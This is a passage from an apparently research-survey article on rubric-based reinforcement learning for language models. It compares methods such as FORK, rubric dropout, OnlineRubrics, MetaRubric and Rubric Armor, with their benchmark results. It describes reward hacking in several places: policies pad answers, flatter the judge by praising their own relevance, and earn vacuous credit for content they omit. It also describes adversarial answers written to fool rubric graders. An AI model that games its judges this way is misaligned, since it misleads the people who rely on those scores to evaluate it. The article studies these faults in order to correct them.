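The paper's own method, FORK, grades precision instead of making it a yes-or-no criterion. A judge splits the answer into units of about one sentence and decides which units help to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one credit, which those units share equally, so if three sentences all tell the user to call an ambulance, each gets a third. The judge then sets a threshold for how much credit makes a unit necessary, and checks separately whether each unit is correct. Precision $P$ is the share of units that pass both tests. The reward combines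 it with coverage $C$:

$$R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives coverage more weight. Suppose a ten-sentence reply to the chest-pain question earns 15 of the 20 points, and seven of its sentences are necessary and correct. With $\beta = 1$, it scores 0.72. If the policy expands the reply to 30 sentences and earns all 20 points, but only nine sentences are necessary and correct, the score falls to 0.46. If the score measured only coverage, it would have risen from 0.75 to 1.

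This formula limits compensation, as do the grouping and vetoes that critics of addition propose. With a plain average of precision and coverage, precision rose by 2.1 points but coverage fell by 6.3, because the policy could make up for missing content by writing short, accurate answers. With $\beta = 1.25$, FORK matched the original reward's coverage (35.8) and almost doubled its precision, to 49.0.

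FORK's gain over the untrained model is smaller than its win rates suggest. On a scale of 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated FORK's answers 5.20 overall and the untrained model's 4.94, but it rated FORK's slightly lower for factual correctness, at 4.81 compared with 4.90. Most of FORK's advantage over ordinary rubric training comes from avoiding the damage that ordinary training does. FORK can also reduce coverage, which fell from 64.4 to 58.9 on ResearchQA, a science benchmark.

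FORK makes gaps in a rubric more harmful. Telling a patient to unlock the front door for the ambulance crew is useful, but if no criterion covers it, the judge may count the sentence as unnecessary. FORK would then penalise the sentence, which an ordinary rubric reward would ignore. The researchers trained only on rubrics written by language models, so it is unknown how large this effect would be with an expert's shorter list.

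### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy can exploit a fixed target. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well-organized", training rewards that shortcut on every prompt that has the criterion. They leave the rubric unchanged but score each training step on a random subset of its criteria, dropping a share $f$ and keeping at least three. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset.

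On average, dropping criteria does not change what the reward favors. Let $u_i$ be answer $i$'s lead over its group's average, in points, and let $\delta_{ki}$ be its verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out independently, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i^{\text{full}}, \qquad \text{Var}(u_i) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{ki}^2$$

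The method therefore works by adding noise, and it adds the most to answers that depend on one heavily weighted criterion. With $f = 0.5$, a 10-point lead from a single criterion has a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 1.6 points when the same lead is spread over ten criteria. The researchers offer this explanation as motivation, not as a proven mechanism.

Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on RubricHub and tested every 20 steps on prompts and rubrics from other benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the same test answers. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

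| Test | Reward | Highest score | Average, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench's hard subset | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench's hard subset | Half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | Half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have had a better model than one who used dropout and kept going. Stopping in time requires either an expensive judge or a cheaper warning sign such as the self-internalization gap, so dropout is most useful when a developer might stop too late.

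The medical gains may be noise. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 with half the criteria dropped and 23.2 with the full rubric, but a second dropout run with the same settings scored 23.1. The researchers repeated a run only for this model size and subject. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is much larger than the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs.

Dropout is less effective when several criteria in a rubric cover the same requirement. If three criteria cover it and each is dropped independently 50% of the time, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similarly worded criteria together. In their comparisons, this raised Claude's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs.

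The method does not correct bad weights, and it can leave out a vital criterion. In the chest-pain rubric, it would drop two of the five criteria at each step, so the emergency-care criterion would be missing 40% of the time. Answer B would beat answer A at those steps, although A would win at all the others. The paper suggests always keeping essential criteria but doesn't test this.

It also reports that POW3R's adaptive weights did worse than fixed weights, scoring 27.0 on HealthBench late in training. However, that version of POW3R lacked the original's category balancing and smoothing, and Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R slightly outperformed fixed weights.

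### Adding criteria during training

Some faults appear only during training, such as answers that praise their own relevance to impress the judge. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for these faults at every training step. Their method, OnlineRubrics, pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. The language model o3-mini lists differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria that are added to the rubric before the judge calculates the rewards.

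The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of human-written rubrics, one for general requests and one for science and mathematics problems. The table compares fixed rubrics with the version that used the previous step's policy as the control.

| Measure | Untrained | Human-written rubrics | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out general rubrics | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Held-out expert rubrics | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
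| GPQA-Diamond | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |

The gains on held-out human rubrics are the most relevant, because those rubrics contain none of the added criteria. The last two rows are less encouraging. Training on human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but adjusting for length removes that whole gain and most of the gain from OnlineRubrics.

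In theory, the training update can differ from the ideal one by at most an amount proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight therefore lowers this limit. By the same argument, adding a criterion that experts would reject raises it, so the benefit depends on o3-mini's judgment.

*Eat Your Precision* retested OnlineRubrics on RubricHub's medical prompts. The model trained with OnlineRubrics beat the untrained model in 10.6% of comparisons, versus 3.1% for the model trained with fixed rubrics. On HealthBench, the rates were 22.1% and 7.1%. The OnlineRubrics model's answers still averaged 8,736 characters, so the added criteria evidently didn't stop the padding.

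### Credit for content that isn't there

Besides missing criteria, rubric-based rewards can suffer from vacuous credit, which Fan and Yoon (2026) define in *MetaRubric* as points for information or an action that the answer omits. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a heart stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge passes it.

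The test used 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything needed to meet that criterion but left the general statements. In a control version, it removed general statements and left the required content.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
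| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The verdicts therefore depended surprisingly little on the content the judges were supposed to check. The rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary answers, because a policy in training learns to write what its judge accepts. Some answers may also have lacked the required content from the start, leaving GPT-5.5 nothing to remove.

One wrongly credited criterion can reverse a training signal. In the group of four chest-pain answers, if the judge wrongly credits B with urging emergency care, B's advantage rises from −0.23 to 0.96, the same as that of D, the perfect answer. A's advantage falls to −0.58, even though A does tell the patient to get help.

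MetaRubric has the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. A small reader model also answers factual questions using only the policy's answer, which adds reward for information the answer actually contains.

The method updates the rubric after each stage of training. Each criterion has one of four severity levels, from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication". The method raises the weight of groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, within limits that prevent a minor criterion from outweighing a more severe one. It would therefore tend to raise the weight of an emergency criterion that no answer meets, whereas POW3R would lower that weight.

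A language model also proposes clearer wording, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a change only if it brings verdicts closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds that it preserves the original meaning.

Qwen3-4B scored 10.56 for accuracy on HealthBench's hard subset when trained with ordinary GRPO, and 13.02 with MetaRubric. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, reached 13.28 without changing the rubric. On PubMedQA, a set of research questions with expert answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20.4 points, but it beat the best alternative algorithm by only 0.2 to 1.8 points.

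The evidence checks also didn't help on their own. When Fan and Yoon kept them but froze the wording and weights, the HealthBench score was 9.85, below that of ordinary GRPO. Each result comes from one training run, so these small differences are uncertain. The evidence from the deletion test that vacuous credit exists is stronger than the evidence from training that MetaRubric fixes it.

### Whose rubric is it after the changes?

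If a model adds or revises criteria, an expert could object that they never approved the resulting reward. The science rubrics in OnlineRubrics average 18 criteria, and a language model adds eight more. If the new criteria carry as much weight on average, the model has set 31% of the total. MetaRubric changed 45.2% of the 10,448 physician-written HealthBench criteria it used. Chen and colleagues add that when the rubric keeps changing, a higher score may reflect a different standard instead of a better policy.

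Supporters of updating rubrics during training reply that a fixed rubric doesn't preserve the expert's intentions either. A criterion stops affecting training once every answer meets it, and the expert wrote the rubric before seeing the faults that training would produce. A rubric that covered the important differences between the original model's answers may therefore miss those between the trained model's answers.

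The best evidence for this reply is that OnlineRubrics improved scores on human-written rubrics that it had not altered. *SkillCoach* (2026) also found that a model's revisions raised a rubric's coverage of human-identified key points from 71.56% to 83.70%, although a language model judged the coverage.

MetaRubric's results further support the objection. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the final rubric alone, it scored 9.04 on HealthBench's hard subset, below the 10.56 that ordinary GRPO reached with the physicians' original criteria. They argue that the sequence of changes matters because each version of the rubric addresses the errors the policy makes at that stage. If so, the final rubric is a tool for training one policy and shouldn't replace the physicians' version as a definition of a good answer.

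Developers can limit how much the reward changes during training. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that no longer distinguish between answers. Developers can also test every version of the policy with the expert's original rubric and show experts a sample of the new criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* proposes rescoring a fixed set of answers throughout training and checking how well the new scores correlate with the original ones, but nobody has validated this measure.

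### Repairing the rubric before training

Experts can review a rubric more easily if it stops changing before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model attacks the rubric by writing an answer that should pass every criterion despite a serious defect, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing the city in Asia. If the answer gets full marks and an independent judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

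Rubrics repaired in this way picked the preferred answer in 77.1% of pairs on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired ones. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Every criterion had equal weight, so the improvement came from choosing and wording the criteria better.

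The researchers then trained three small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones. These results suggest that the repaired rubrics are better, but they don't show how long the repairs keep working, because the paper doesn't compare the training judge with a stronger one as training continues. The attacker can also miss shortcuts that the policy later finds.

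*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses very good answers instead of deliberately bad ones. In its model of training, the trained policy's probability of writing an answer with reward $r$ is proportional to the original model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If rewards start out evenly spread between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, answers from the top tenth make up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and answers from the bottom half make up less than 1%. Mistakes in ranking the best answers therefore matter most.

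This theory doesn't explain the worst reward hacking. If the reward only reverses the order within the top tenth of answers, a policy optimised very strongly against it will still write answers better than about 90% of the original model's. Quality can decline severely only if poor answers get the top scores.

In each round of their method, the current rubric scores a pool of answers from strong models. GPT-4.1 then compares the top two and refines the criteria to separate them. In one medical example, GPT-4.1 separated two tied answers by adding a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

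Training Qwen3-8B-Base on the original health rubrics gave a 21.7% win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. Refining the rubrics over four rounds with varied answers raised the win rate to 34.4% and the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. Win rates still declined eventually, but much later than with the original rubrics. The refined rubrics remained poor at separating strong answers. They scored the preferred answer higher in 47.9% of pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

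### Who judged the improvements

The next table gives one main result for each remedy. Gains are measured against a fixed or unrefined rubric, except for heavier absence criteria and FORK, whose win rates are against the untrained model.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who judged the result | Gain | Part played by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier absence criteria | Weights | GPT-5.4 without a rubric | Win rate from 3.1% to 8.5% | None |
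| FORK | Formula | GPT-5.4 without a rubric | Win rate from 3.1% to 68.0% | None |
| Rubric dropout | Criteria counted at each step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with new rubrics | Late HealthBench score from 28.2 to 30.1 | Physicians wrote the test rubrics |
| OnlineRubrics | Adds criteria during training | Gemini 2.5 Pro with held-out rubrics | Expert-rubric score from 39.2 to 41.5 | Wrote the original training and test rubrics |
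| MetaRubric | Evidence checks, wording and weights | GPT-5.5 with HealthBench rubrics | Accuracy score from 10.56 to 13.02 | Physicians wrote the original training and test rubrics |
| RubricArmor | Criteria before training | GPT-4.1 comparing whole answers | Adjusted win rate from 30.2% to 33.6% | None |
| Refinement on strong answers | Criteria before training | GPT-4.1 comparing whole answers | Win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% | None |

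A language model judged the final answers in every row. The last row is the most circular because GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini applied them in training, and GPT-4.1 chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately to isolate the effect of refinement, but it means a policy could win by learning GPT-4.1's preferences. Their HealthBench gain is better evidence because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria. RubricArmor has a milder version of the problem, since it used GPT-4.1-mini to apply the rubrics and GPT-4.1 to judge the trained policies.

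The dropout study used a judge from another company and rubrics that shared no criteria with those used in training. But its main measure is a rubric score, so it could miss faults that rubrics leave out. OnlineRubrics and MetaRubric also improved results on questions with answer keys, where a judge's preferences can't affect the score. However, OnlineRubrics' gain on GPQA-Diamond was about four of 198 questions.

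FORK's judge used Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions, whose emphasis on factual errors may favor a method that trains the policy to avoid them. With different instructions, FORK's win rate on the RubricHub prompts rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. The win rate of a variant that used precision criteria written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, overtaking FORK. The second comparison did not include the heavier absence criteria, so the poor result for those criteria rests on one set of instructions.
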